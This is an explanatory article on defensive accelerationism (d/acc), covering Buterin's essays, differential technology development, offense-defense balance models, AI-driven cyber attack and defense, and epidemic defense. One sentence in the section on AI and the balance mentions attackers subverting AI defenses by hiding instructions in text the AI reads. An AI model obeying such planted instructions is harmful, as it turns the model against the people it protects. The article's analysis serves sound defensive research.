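# Defensive Accelerationism: Speeding Up Protective Technology to Make Attack Harder

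## What defensive accelerationism proposes

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a proposal to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and to spread them so that nobody depends on a central protector. The name comes from Vitalik Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism*, posted on 27 November 2023. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared record kept by many computers so that no single owner can rewrite it. He describes d/acc as extending the values behind that work, such as decentralization and resistance to censorship, to other technologies, including vaccines and air filters.

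The similar label def/acc is broader and covers any effort to build defensive technology, for instance through startups, whether or not the result is decentralized. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, noted that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a program inspired by the essay.

### How the idea arose

The essay was a reply to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published six weeks earlier by a fellow optimist, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023). He wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. He trusted markets to steer its development. He believed slowing AI would cost lives and called those preventable deaths "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", the concern that something could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as one of the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign"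 against technology.

The first two names on his closing list of "patron saints" are Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the pseudonyms of founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement that favors speeding up technology in general. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Beff tried to ground the movement in physics. He argued that life captures energy from its surroundings, that the laws of thermodynamics make futures more probable in which matter does this better, and that intelligence and capitalism are later forms of the same process. He also argued that regulators cannot steer a chaotic system because they work with simple models of it, while competing firms keep adapting. Beff professed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which leaves room for machines to succeed humans.

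Buterin accepted much of the optimism. He points out that on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the two world wars appear as dents, outweighed by the gains from food, sanitation and medicine. He thinks the American drug regulator is far too slow. But he argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that firms maximizing profit will not find the right direction on their own. His evidence is mostly environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved so much because decades of concern about the climate drew engineers, companies and public money to them. These cases show that people can steer technology on purpose, but they are easier than what d/acc asks for. Smog and ozone loss could be measured before anyone paid to stop them, whereas much of d/acc is protection against attacks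 that have not happened yet.

He had two further reservations about e/acc. He argued that AI is a new type of mind that may overtake human abilities, and that the good record of earlier inventions is a poor guide to it. Enthusiasm for military technology also seemed to him to require believing that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future.

Ten days before the essay came out, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) said he was fired for being "not consistently candid" with the board. Employees threatened to quit en masse, and the company decided to rehire him four days after the firing. Buterin called the governance structure "an abject failure" because a handful of unaccountable people had acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves. He also thought the dispute involved the dangers of superintelligence (AI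 that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking) and whether OpenAI was moving too fast.

That part of his reading has not held up well. According to the summary that OpenAI released in 2024, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that Altman's firing came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A committee of OpenAI's own board had hired the firm, but later testimony is consistent with its finding. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports on a trial at which the former director Helen Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning honesty and resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". The complaint about structure still stands, since it does not depend on the board's motives. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without warning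 key stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns.

The episode left Buterin distrustful of rescue plans that hand a few people "extreme and opaque power". He had also been running polls on three social platforms, asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or let a single company, government or international body have a monopoly on it with a ten-year head start. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small, and people who answer a cryptocurrency developer's questions online are not a representative sample of the public. Still, the result explains why he sought a response to AI risk that did not depend on a central authority. Two days after the essay was published, the physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, described it as a synthesis of many ideas "often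 thought to be in tension".

### What the "d" stands for

Buterin uses the "d" in d/acc to stand for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Defense" means favoring tools that make protecting easier than attacking. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an idea from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The idea is to change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. "Decentralization" means that people can defend themselves without relying on large central actors. "Democracy" covers tools that help groups make decisions together, such as pol.is, software that finds points on which opposed camps agree. The follow-up essay *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) combines the words as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

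It is not obvious that these belong in one program, and part of Buterin's case for joining them comes from an experiment that went badly. Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in the Ethereum community, pools donations for projects of public benefit and lets many small donors influence where the money goes. In its fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting donors also pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that communities without a central authority are good at rewarding good things but bad at punishing harmful ones, which is why even democratic organizations leave decisions about punishment to a board. Defensive technology helps avoid this problem, because a group that is hard to harm has fewer punishments to agree on. If the internet is secure, governments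 have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody needs to go after individuals for spreading disease. Buterin also argues that easy defense favors open government, citing the freedom that mountains gave Switzerland and the Zomia highlands of Southeast Asia.

The *offense-defense balance* is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defender, relative to what the defender spends. With a $30 bicycle lock, for example, the balance favors the owner if a thief needs a $300 power tool to open it, and the thief if a $10 cutter is enough.

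A technology or a world is *defense-favoring* when protecting something takes much less time, effort or money than taking or destroying it. For example, some phones scramble their contents until someone enters the passcode. The owner spends a second typing, while a thief who wants the photographs may spend weeks and get nothing.

A *multipolar* situation has several independent centers of power, none able to rule the others. The opposite is one with a *hegemon*, a single actor or alliance able to dominate all the rest.

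*Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before it. For example, once a city lays out its streets and owners build along them, the street plan can outlast every building on it. Buterin worries about a much worse case, a totalitarian regime. He argues that rulers of large empires could never watch everyone, because distance and limited attention left places where opponents could hide and regroup. AI could remove the limit on attention. If a company of 500 employees can serve over a hundred million customers, a political elite of 500 might control a whole country with similar tools, and with enough surveillance their regime might never fall.

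### Four domains of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He splits atoms by scale, into large physical things and biology, and bits by how hard it is for reasonable people to agree on who the attacker is.

In the physical domain, he emphasizes resilient infrastructure rather than missile shields. He reasons that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so tools that let people live for a time without long international supply lines would save many lives. Such tools are also hard to use for attack. He includes settlements on other planets as a backup in case of disaster on Earth. In the biological domain, he wants to make it harder for airborne disease to spread, through cleaner indoor air, early detection, and vaccines that local facilities can make from open designs. His goal is for vaccines to be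 widely available less than a month after an outbreak starts.

Cyber defense and information defense differ in whether people agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that someone who breaks into a digital wallet is in the wrong, so stopping intruders is cyber defense. When someone posts a misleading claim about an election, the parties will dispute who is deceiving whom, so tools for that situation are information defense. Buterin admires one such tool, Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on Twitter (now X) when users from across the political spectrum approve of it. Scams fall somewhere between, since people agree about them more than about politics and less than about theft. A locked device can protect its owner by itself, but judging what is true requires a large group of people, so information defense is more collective and may leave more room for disputes over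 who runs it.

Buterin concedes that his classification is imprecise. He says calling a tool like pol.is "defense" stretches the term, because it helps well-meaning people find agreement rather than repelling anyone. Nuclear weapons favor attack while nuclear power is neutral, and whether a technology favors attack or defense can change over time. He compares "defense" to "freedom", a word people keep using although they disagree about exactly what it covers. The comparison is fair for a philosophy, but anyone deciding which laboratories to fund will need a more precise rule.

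Buterin imagines the domains working together in 2042. A new virus appears, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60 percent. Pocket air testers receive an update to detect the virus, and cryptography keeps the data they share private. Plans for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can produce are due within weeks. Air filters have already reduced transmission. About 60 percent of people also wear a mask if their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, so each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Two months later the outbreak is over, without any government orders.

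### Dropping one element at a time

In the January 2025 essay, Buterin also tests whether all the adjectives in the long name are necessary by removing one commitment at a time and asking what remains.

Without the defensive part, d/acc becomes a decentralized e/acc that aims to build everything and make sure no one monopolizes it. Some people who use the d/acc label take this view, he notes, and one strand openly describes its focus as "OFFENSE". This approach may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group its supporters fear. But where attacking is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, and of someone rising to power by offering protection and then staying on top permanently. Spreading AI widely also doesn't address the worry that humans as a whole could lose power to AI systems.

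He thinks defense without decentralization has a lasting appeal because it promises safety through control. His extreme example is a scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. A milder one is the secrecy that lets makers of food and vaccines escape public scrutiny. He argues that the central authority is often itself the danger, and he uses Covid as evidence. Several governments funded research into making viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and mandates provoked a political backlash. The research funding is weak evidence because the origin of the virus remains disputed. The World Health Organization's delay is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a hidden accident, and one authority's mistake affected everyone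 who relied on it.

The remaining option is decentralized defense without acceleration, which means trying to slow technology or economic growth. Buterin objects that growth has been massively good for people, so delay does harm, and that in a world without totalitarian enforcement, whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants exceptions, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but says these strategies cannot work forever. His general preference for acceleration also allows for a temporary pause. In the same essay, he says that if liability laws proved too weak against AI risk, he would favor the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years to give society time to prepare.

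The test explains well why each neighboring position is uncomfortable, but it does less to show that the full combination is possible. Someone who favors central control can agree that the center may fail and still believe that scattered defenses would fail sooner, and the test does not rule that out.

### Surviving and thriving

Buterin came to see a gap in the 2023 version, which offered people protection but little else to want. In 2025 he added an axis that runs from "survive" to "thrive" and placed technologies from every domain along it. He argues that the two ends share much of the same science. Solar panels and batteries keep a town running when the grid fails, and they also make clean growth cheaper. Much recent Covid research looks at the virus lingering in the body as a cause of long Covid, and he tentatively suggests that lingering viruses might also help explain Alzheimer's disease.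 Community Notes and pol.is are similarly related information tools, the first built for hostile settings and the second for fairly cooperative ones.

The new axis also made room for his hopes for superintelligence, which had not fit well with the rest. He wants developers to build AI as a tool that people direct, then link people and machines more closely through devices such as brain-computer interfaces, until the most capable minds combine both. If he is right about the overlap, there is also a strategic benefit, because work that pays for itself in ordinary times can get funding before people fear an attack.

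After three years of fast progress in AI, Buterin still refuses to bet on trustworthy leaders. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) disagrees with the writer Scott Alexander, who wants the more careful AI companies to build very powerful systems first and use their lead to make those systems safe. Buterin sees this as the same plan as the openly nationalist version, in which "we are the good guys" and must therefore build such systems before others do. He says he has only medium confidence in his view.

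Supporters of such a race can reply that d/acc has to succeed in a world where several companies are already racing. So one question is whether the strategy can work, which requires people to identify protective technologies in advance, deploy them in time, and rely on them against a developer with far stronger AI. The other is how d/acc would distribute power. If attacks rarely succeed, tyrants find it hard to conquer their neighbors, but those neighbors, or their own subjects, may find it just as hard to remove the tyrants.

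## How the choice and timing of technologies could tip the balance

Buterin's program depends on the order in which inventions arrive, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued for changing that order two decades earlier. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argued that a world of many independent powers can rarely stop everyone from developing a profitable technology. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a machine that copies itself in the wild and could destroy the biosphere, because a single breach could be final. Bostrom thought people still have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and so over which comes first. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, for example, he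 wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons.

Buterin kept this idea but dropped most of Bostrom's politics. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing because it makes rules easier to enforce. He thought an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral, but useful if a country "we identify as responsible" makes it. In an extreme case, he would have accepted a preemptive strike on a state that refused to regulate a world-ending technology. Each of these positions depends on a trustworthy power, which Buterin refuses to assume. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post, also points out that defensive accelerationism puts more weight on speeding up defense than on slowing offense, whereas Bostrom stressed both.

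Bostrom argued that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, even if it will be built eventually. The argument appears in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduced in the forum summary *Differential technological development*. He was answering the objection that if a technology is possible, somebody will build it whatever anyone else does. He accepted much of this objection. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them. He also noticed that scientists raise the objection when a government proposes to cut their funding but almost never when it proposes to increase it.

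The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if the same ones are eventually invented. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Sandberg imagines a history in which people discovered vaccines before they began crossing oceans. Vaccines didn't depend on long sea voyages, and having them first might have spared the peoples of the Americas the epidemics that European ships brought. He also imagines space rockets arriving before nuclear weapons, so that some people might have been living off the planet by the time anyone could destroy it.

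### Three ways to reduce a technology's risk

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and funders in *Differential technology development*. They started from climate policy, where public support for low-emission energy has reduced the harm from fossil fuels, and asked whether the same approach could work for synthetic biology and AI. Most efforts at responsible innovation try to shape one technology at a time, but they wanted funders to consider how each technology in a whole portfolio changes the risk from the others.

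Sandbrink and colleagues describe three ways in which one technology can make another less dangerous:

- A *safety technology* modifies the dangerous one. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that engineers began adding to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- A *defensive technology* leaves the dangerous one alone and reduces the damage it does, as a vaccine does for a virus.
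- A *substitute* provides the same benefit with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced the ones damaging the ozone layer.

Most of what Buterin calls defense belongs in the middle category, although the solar panels he admires are substitutes. The lock shows the risk of leaving safety until last. The military resented it, many weapons went without it for years, and according to one account, officers set the codes to all zeros.

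The paper's claims became more modest over successive revisions. The abstract of the original 2022 version called the idea a "responsible innovation principle" and said it could help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. The December 2023 version described it as one way to generate options, not a substitute for broader governance. The journal version came out in 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*. All three versions say the idea works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and someone can change when it arrives. The paper concludes that both are "sometimes viable".

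### A window of vulnerability

Bostrom wrote of a "period of vulnerability" between the development of a dangerous technology and the deployment of adequate defenses. As a simple model, suppose that a new attack capability arrives in 2030, a defense that ends the danger arrives in 2040, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year in between. With a constant yearly rate *r* over *T* years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−*rT*), so the risk is 1 − exp(−*rT*). Here that is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. This is slightly less than 20% because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived the years before it.

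| What changes | Attack arrives | Defense arrives | Gap | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years | 18.1% |
| Defense comes five years earlier | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years | 9.5% |
| Attack comes five years later | 2035 | 2040 | 5 years | 9.5% |
| Defense comes five years earlier, attack four years earlier | 2026 | 2035 | 9 years | 16.5% |

Only the length of the gap matters in this model, so delaying the attack by a year helps exactly as much as bringing the defense forward by a year. The last row covers research that helps both sides. If a program brings the defense five years closer but also brings the attack four years closer, the gap shrinks by only one year. If it brought the attack six years closer, the gap would grow by a year and the program would do harm.

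d/acc differs from a general wish to go faster, because in the model, moving both dates forward by the same number of years leaves the risk unchanged. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in a passage quoted in the forum summary: if someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the same things would have happened in the long run, a hundred years sooner. A supporter of e/acc could reply that real acceleration also shortens the gap between the two dates. If everything moved twice as fast from the start of 2026, the attack would arrive in 2028 and the defense in 2033, and the risk would fall to 9.5%, as much as it does from the targeted push. Bostrom used this reasoning when he argued for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology, since superintelligence could shorten the wait for defenses. However, general acceleration also brings forward later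 dangerous technologies, each of which may open its own window of risk, with less time to prepare for it.

Two of the model's assumptions favor the defender. One is that the defense works perfectly, and the other is that people start using it the year it arrives. A vaccine design that stays in a laboratory until 2045 protects no one in 2040. The assumption of a constant 2% yearly risk, however, understates the benefit of finishing the defense early, because few people can use a new weapon at first and more can as the knowledge spreads. If the yearly rate starts at zero and climbs steadily to 4% over the ten years, the total risk is still 18.1%, but finishing the defense five years early reduces it to 4.9%, because the last years were the most dangerous. This is a good reason to believe the claim by Sandbrink and colleagues that late efforts can still help. All these dates also assume that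 nothing overtakes them, which people who expect superintelligence within a few years will doubt.

### Which technologies a push can bring forward

Sandberg looked at past attempts to ban technologies before asking whether speeding them up works any better. None of the bans he examined worked completely. Bans have tended to succeed when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and enormous plants, and hardly anyone wants human cloning. Bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in high demand. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the export of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy.

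Speeding up a good technology takes much less agreement than stopping a harmful one. When many independent groups can each take a harmful step, sooner or later one of them will misjudge it and go ahead, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. The same independence helps a protective project, which needs only one backer. If ten funders judge a worthwhile project independently, and each has a 20% chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This suits d/acc, whose supporters want progress that does not wait for a central authority.

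Money will not speed up everything. Solar power is a better guide to acceleration than the usual examples, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. The price of a solar panel fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled, so early buyers made panels cheaper for everyone who came later. Sandberg expects a push to work best when the technology acts directly on the danger, improves on something that already exists, and spreads easily. He adds that being unglamorous is often a good sign, presumably because neglected work has more room to improve. One of his clearest cases is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Engineers understood the threat long before anyone could build a machine capable of it, and the new encryption does the same job as the old.

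People have a poor record of foreseeing what inventions will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to shape surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used a translation to help build the stealth bomber. Sandberg replies that some cases are much easier. Physicists could tell before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because the energies involved are so different. A funder might do well to support only projects whose effects are about that predictable, but this would exclude many of the most debated technologies, including AI.

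### Measuring the balance

Choosing which technologies to speed up requires some way of telling whether they help attackers or defenders. The nearest thing to a method comes from the study of war. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined how one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten its neighbors into arming. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) recounts his argument that this gets worse as attacking gets easier, because each state has more to fear and more reason to strike first. Jervis described the ease of attack by how much a given investment in attack achieves against a given investment in defense, and by how much a side gains from moving first. He also asked whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state may protect itself without alarming anyone.

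Critics complained that the offense-defense balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 million and an invader would need to spend $3 million to succeed, the balance is 3 to 1. They left out the advantage of moving first, which they treated as a separate matter. For a bicycle lock, the ratio would be the cost of the tools a thief needs divided by the cost of the lock.

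Other critics doubt that anyone can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. A tank can lead an invasion or drive one back. A fortress frees soldiers to attack somewhere else, and a missile shield could let a country strike first without fear of retaliation. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether a meaningful balance between offense and defense exists. He explains that defensive realists think states may be able to infer each other's intentions from the forces they choose, while offensive realists think this is hopeless because aggressors have a strong incentive to mislead.

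The critics are right about most weapons, but their argument is weaker against the cost ratio, which doesn't require anyone to label a weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of *an* offense-defense balance, specific to an aim, a form of conflict and a set of opponents. There is no general answer to whether a tank is defensive, but there is an answer to how much it would cost one army to cross one border, even if it is hard to find. For d/acc, "Does this make it more expensive to infect the people in this building?" is therefore a better question than "Is this technology defensive?", which is usually too vague.

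How far the balance moves also matters. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyzes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a strong advantage, since they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worse when offense has a strong advantage, though the resulting wars tend to be small, quick and less destructive. They do worst in between, where deterrence requires huge arsenals and any war that breaks out is large. So a program that moved the world partway from easy attack toward easy defense could leave states worse off than before. The model is about governments that arm against one another, so this concern applies much less to technologies like clean indoor air, which don't threaten other states.

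### Why more spending can help the attacker first

Assuming a fixed ratio between attack and defense spending means assuming that if $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defense, $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this often fails because the ratio changes as both sides spend more. In two quite different models, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

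One model of invasion has a border with ten points where an army could cross. Each side can fit at most one unit of force at a point, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its force. If each side has one unit, the attacker puts it all at one point and meets a tenth of a unit. It loses twice the defenders' strength, so 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four each, the figure drops back to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because every point now holds half a unit and the attacker has no room to bring more than twice that. Equal growth in both armies therefore helps the attacker at first, but later helps the defender as it becomes able to cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest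 that France's Maginot Line, which stopped short of the Belgian border, might have done better in a war where both sides had twice the resources.

The other model is about *zero days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for fixing them do not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker is left with the flaws that it found and the defender missed. The expected number of these is 100*p*(1 − *p*), which is 9 when both sides barely look (*p* = 0.1), rises to 25 at *p* = 0.5, and falls back to 9 at *p* = 0.9 and about 1 at *p* = 0.99.

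When both sides invest little in searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so defensive searching achieves little. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that this was the real situation, and that finding flaws might not be worth the effort. In the model, his argument holds for small investments. When both sides invest heavily, they find nearly all the flaws, and every flaw that both find is fixed.

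An expected value of 1 can still leave the defender exposed, since an attacker may need only one way in. At *p* = 0.99, the attacker still has about a 63% chance of holding at least one unfixed flaw. To bring that chance below 5%, both sides would have to find about 99.95% of the flaws. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. On the other hand, it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favors the defender.

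They identify four conditions that together guarantee the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- Before then, there are gaps that an attacker can exploit.
- One gap is enough for some success, and no gaps means no success.

The condition about covering every point is the most likely to fail. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. If ten missiles come, about five get through, and if a hundred come, about fifty do. More spending on both sides helps the attacker, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to stop every missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. They leave pathogen attacks and tricks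 that work on people, such as phishing, for future work.

More effort on defense is not enough for d/acc to work. Its proponents also need to judge, for each domain, whether defenders can ever block every route of attack and how bad things will get before they do. A defense program that stalls halfway can leave people at the point where the danger is greatest.

### What AI does to the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe treated AI mainly as a way for both sides to invest more. Software is easy to copy, so a tool that can find one flaw can soon search for thousands. They expected automated searching to favor attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, unless the two sides found enough of the same flaws to protect the defender from the start. AI has since improved quickly at finding flaws, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine whether the world is now in the phase that favors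 attackers or the one that favors defenders.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organizations whose security lags behind the best. Its main caution is that the later gain for defenders assumes that companies invest in defense. A small hospital, for example, may not make that investment. In the example with 100 flaws, if the defender finds 10% and the attacker finds 90%, the attacker is left with 81 to exploit.

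Some evidence points to a more even contest. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on competitions in which AI agents attack each other's systems while protecting their own, and lose credit if their services go offline. When any successful patch counted as a defense, the rate of successful defense was higher than the rate of break-ins, at about 54% to 28%. When a defense counted only if the service stayed up, the difference was not statistically significant. That is weak evidence of equality, since a small sample can hide a real difference. The usual argument for an attacker's advantage is that attackers need only one success, can tolerate many failures and do not have to keep anything running, while defenders are slow to install fixes. The contests leave out the slow repairs and old equipment that make real organizations vulnerable, as the paper acknowledges. They do show that attackers do not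 automatically have the advantage when both sides have the same tools and time.

Defenders are worse off where defense still depends on human attention. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says that anyone with a language model can produce a plausible but false report of a security flaw in seconds, which an expert may then spend hours or days checking. An attacker can also hide a new flaw inside a repair that looks helpful. The paper cites research suggesting that this attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and that automated checks catch only around 62% of such repairs. It predicts that AI defenses will restore the balance in the long run, but warns that attackers can attack these defenses too, for instance by hiding instructions in text the AI reads.

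Research effort seems to lean toward attack as well, at least in the study of how AI systems fail. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the works cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. In another 21 surveys, the average was 2.15. Zhang does not argue that the numbers should be equal, and defenders often learn what to fix from attack papers. The counts are also weak evidence of how much money each side spends, and they don't measure whether the defenses work. But they suggest that researchers have stronger incentives to break AI systems than to protect them, and funders could change that fairly cheaply.

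The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on advanced AI, cites a study which found that offense currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. The report also says that the balance can shift unpredictably, and leaves open how to steer it.

### Technologies that serve both sides

The most common objection to d/acc is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. Attackers can also use a program that finds software flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this as its main example of a defensive tool that may speed up attacks. Research into how a virus evades the immune system might help people make better vaccines or more dangerous viruses. If most defensive research is like this, the realistic case in the window model is the one where the attack comes four years earlier, and d/acc would take a lot of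 effort to reduce the risk only from 18.1% to 16.5%. It could even increase the risk without anyone noticing, since nobody can observe when the attack would otherwise have come.

Buterin's main answer is to choose technologies with little offensive use, which is part of why he prefers resilient infrastructure to missile shields. An air filter does not help anyone spread a disease, and a town's ability to produce its own power for a month does not threaten its neighbors.

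This answer works well for physical protection and less well for software. With software, it also matters who gets the tool first and who can act on what it finds. A company that scans its own code before releasing it can fix the flaws before attackers can scan it, so the scanner helps the defender more than the attacker. The advantage lasts only as long as the fixes reach users quickly. AI is a harder case because no choice of application will make a general reasoning system purely defensive. Sandberg warns that differential development is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are numerous and hard to predict.

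### Relabeling existing work

Another worry is that people will adopt the label without changing what they do. Almost any technology protects someone from something, so a weapons company, a cryptocurrency startup and an AI laboratory could each describe its existing plans as defensive. Buterin's essay made this easier by presenting d/acc to supporters of e/acc as a more selective version of their own view, and to effective altruists as differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Introducing Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin remarked that the essay may be the only thing ever shared approvingly by both Marc Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes. Such wide agreement could mean that Buterin found real common ground, or that each reader saw a reason to carry on as before.

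Buterin replies that the program asks people to choose. In the interview he describes a man chased by a bear along a road that forks toward a bright castle and a dark one. The man should neither stand still nor run without looking where the road goes. Buterin also says his program excludes the strand that openly favors offense, even though it uses the same label.

This sets a standard but doesn't make anyone meet it. Nielsen (2024) thinks the larger problem is to align the institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential development, so that people are rewarded for building protective technology. Entrepreneur First's def/acc program is a small step in that direction. It pays people a living stipend for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas, in return for an option to invest $250,000 in the company. Because the founders start from scratch, they have less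 existing work to relabel as defensive, although some might have started a similar company anyway.

A label may be useful even if it changes behavior only a little. Suppose that in the window model the defense needs 14 years of work, from 2026 to 2040, and the idea persuades people to put in 10% more effort. If progress keeps pace with effort, the defense arrives about 15 months sooner and the risk falls from 18.1% to 16.0%. If the extra 10% consists of existing projects under a new label, the risk stays at 18.1%.

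## Defending against epidemics

Buterin has worked out his defense against epidemics in unusual detail, and researchers have tested parts of it. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined someone releasing an airborne disease that kills 45% of the people it infects, takes a long time to cause symptoms and has a reproduction number of 18. The *reproduction number* is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when the number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. The first strain of Covid had a reproduction number of about 3, and 18 is near the top of the usual estimates for measles.

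Buterin said that such a disease would now reach every major city before anyone had thought about how to respond. He proposes a series of defenses, from early detection to vaccines. Each one slows the spread and gives the next more time to work, so no single step has to stop the disease.

### Noticing an outbreak early

Infected people shed many viruses into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill enough to see a doctor. A laboratory that samples one treatment plant can therefore monitor much of a city without testing individuals. Most programs use targeted tests, which detect only the pathogens they are designed to find. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can also reveal a new virus, but it costs more, and a rare virus is easy to miss among the bacteria.

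In 2022, sewage sampling in London revealed a poliovirus that was spreading without any known cases of paralysis there, and health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. This is roughly how supporters of d/acc hope detection will work. It was an easy case, though, because laboratories already knew to look for polio and doctors already had a vaccine. The United States has run a national sewage monitoring program since 2020, and other countries have similar ones, but these programs mostly track known diseases, and they miss people whose homes aren't connected to a sewer.

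Buterin would also look for outbreaks in public data, such as a sudden rise in social media posts from people who feel ill. He thinks good tools of this kind might have caught Covid about a month sooner, and that no government could hide an outbreak if anyone could run them. That month is a guess. If cases double every three days, 30 days is ten doublings, so a response that began a month earlier would start with about a thousandth as many cases.

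### How cleaner air lowers the risk

There are two main ways to clean indoor air besides letting more of it in from outside. A fan can push it through a fine filter, usually a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter, or ultraviolet light can disable the microbes floating in it. Researchers often estimate the benefit with the Wells-Riley equation, which came out of a study of a measles outbreak. *Case Study of Airborne Pathogen Dispersion Patterns in Emergency Departments* uses it in this form:

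P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

P is the probability that a susceptible person in the room catches the disease. I is the number of infectious people, q is the number of infectious doses (*quanta*) each of them gives off per hour, p is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, t is the time spent in the room, and Q is the volume of clean air the room receives per hour. A quantum is a hypothetical unit that researchers usually estimate by working backward from past outbreaks. According to *Estimating the nationwide transmission risk of measles in US schools*, someone who breathes in one quantum has a 63% chance of infection (1 − e^(−1)).

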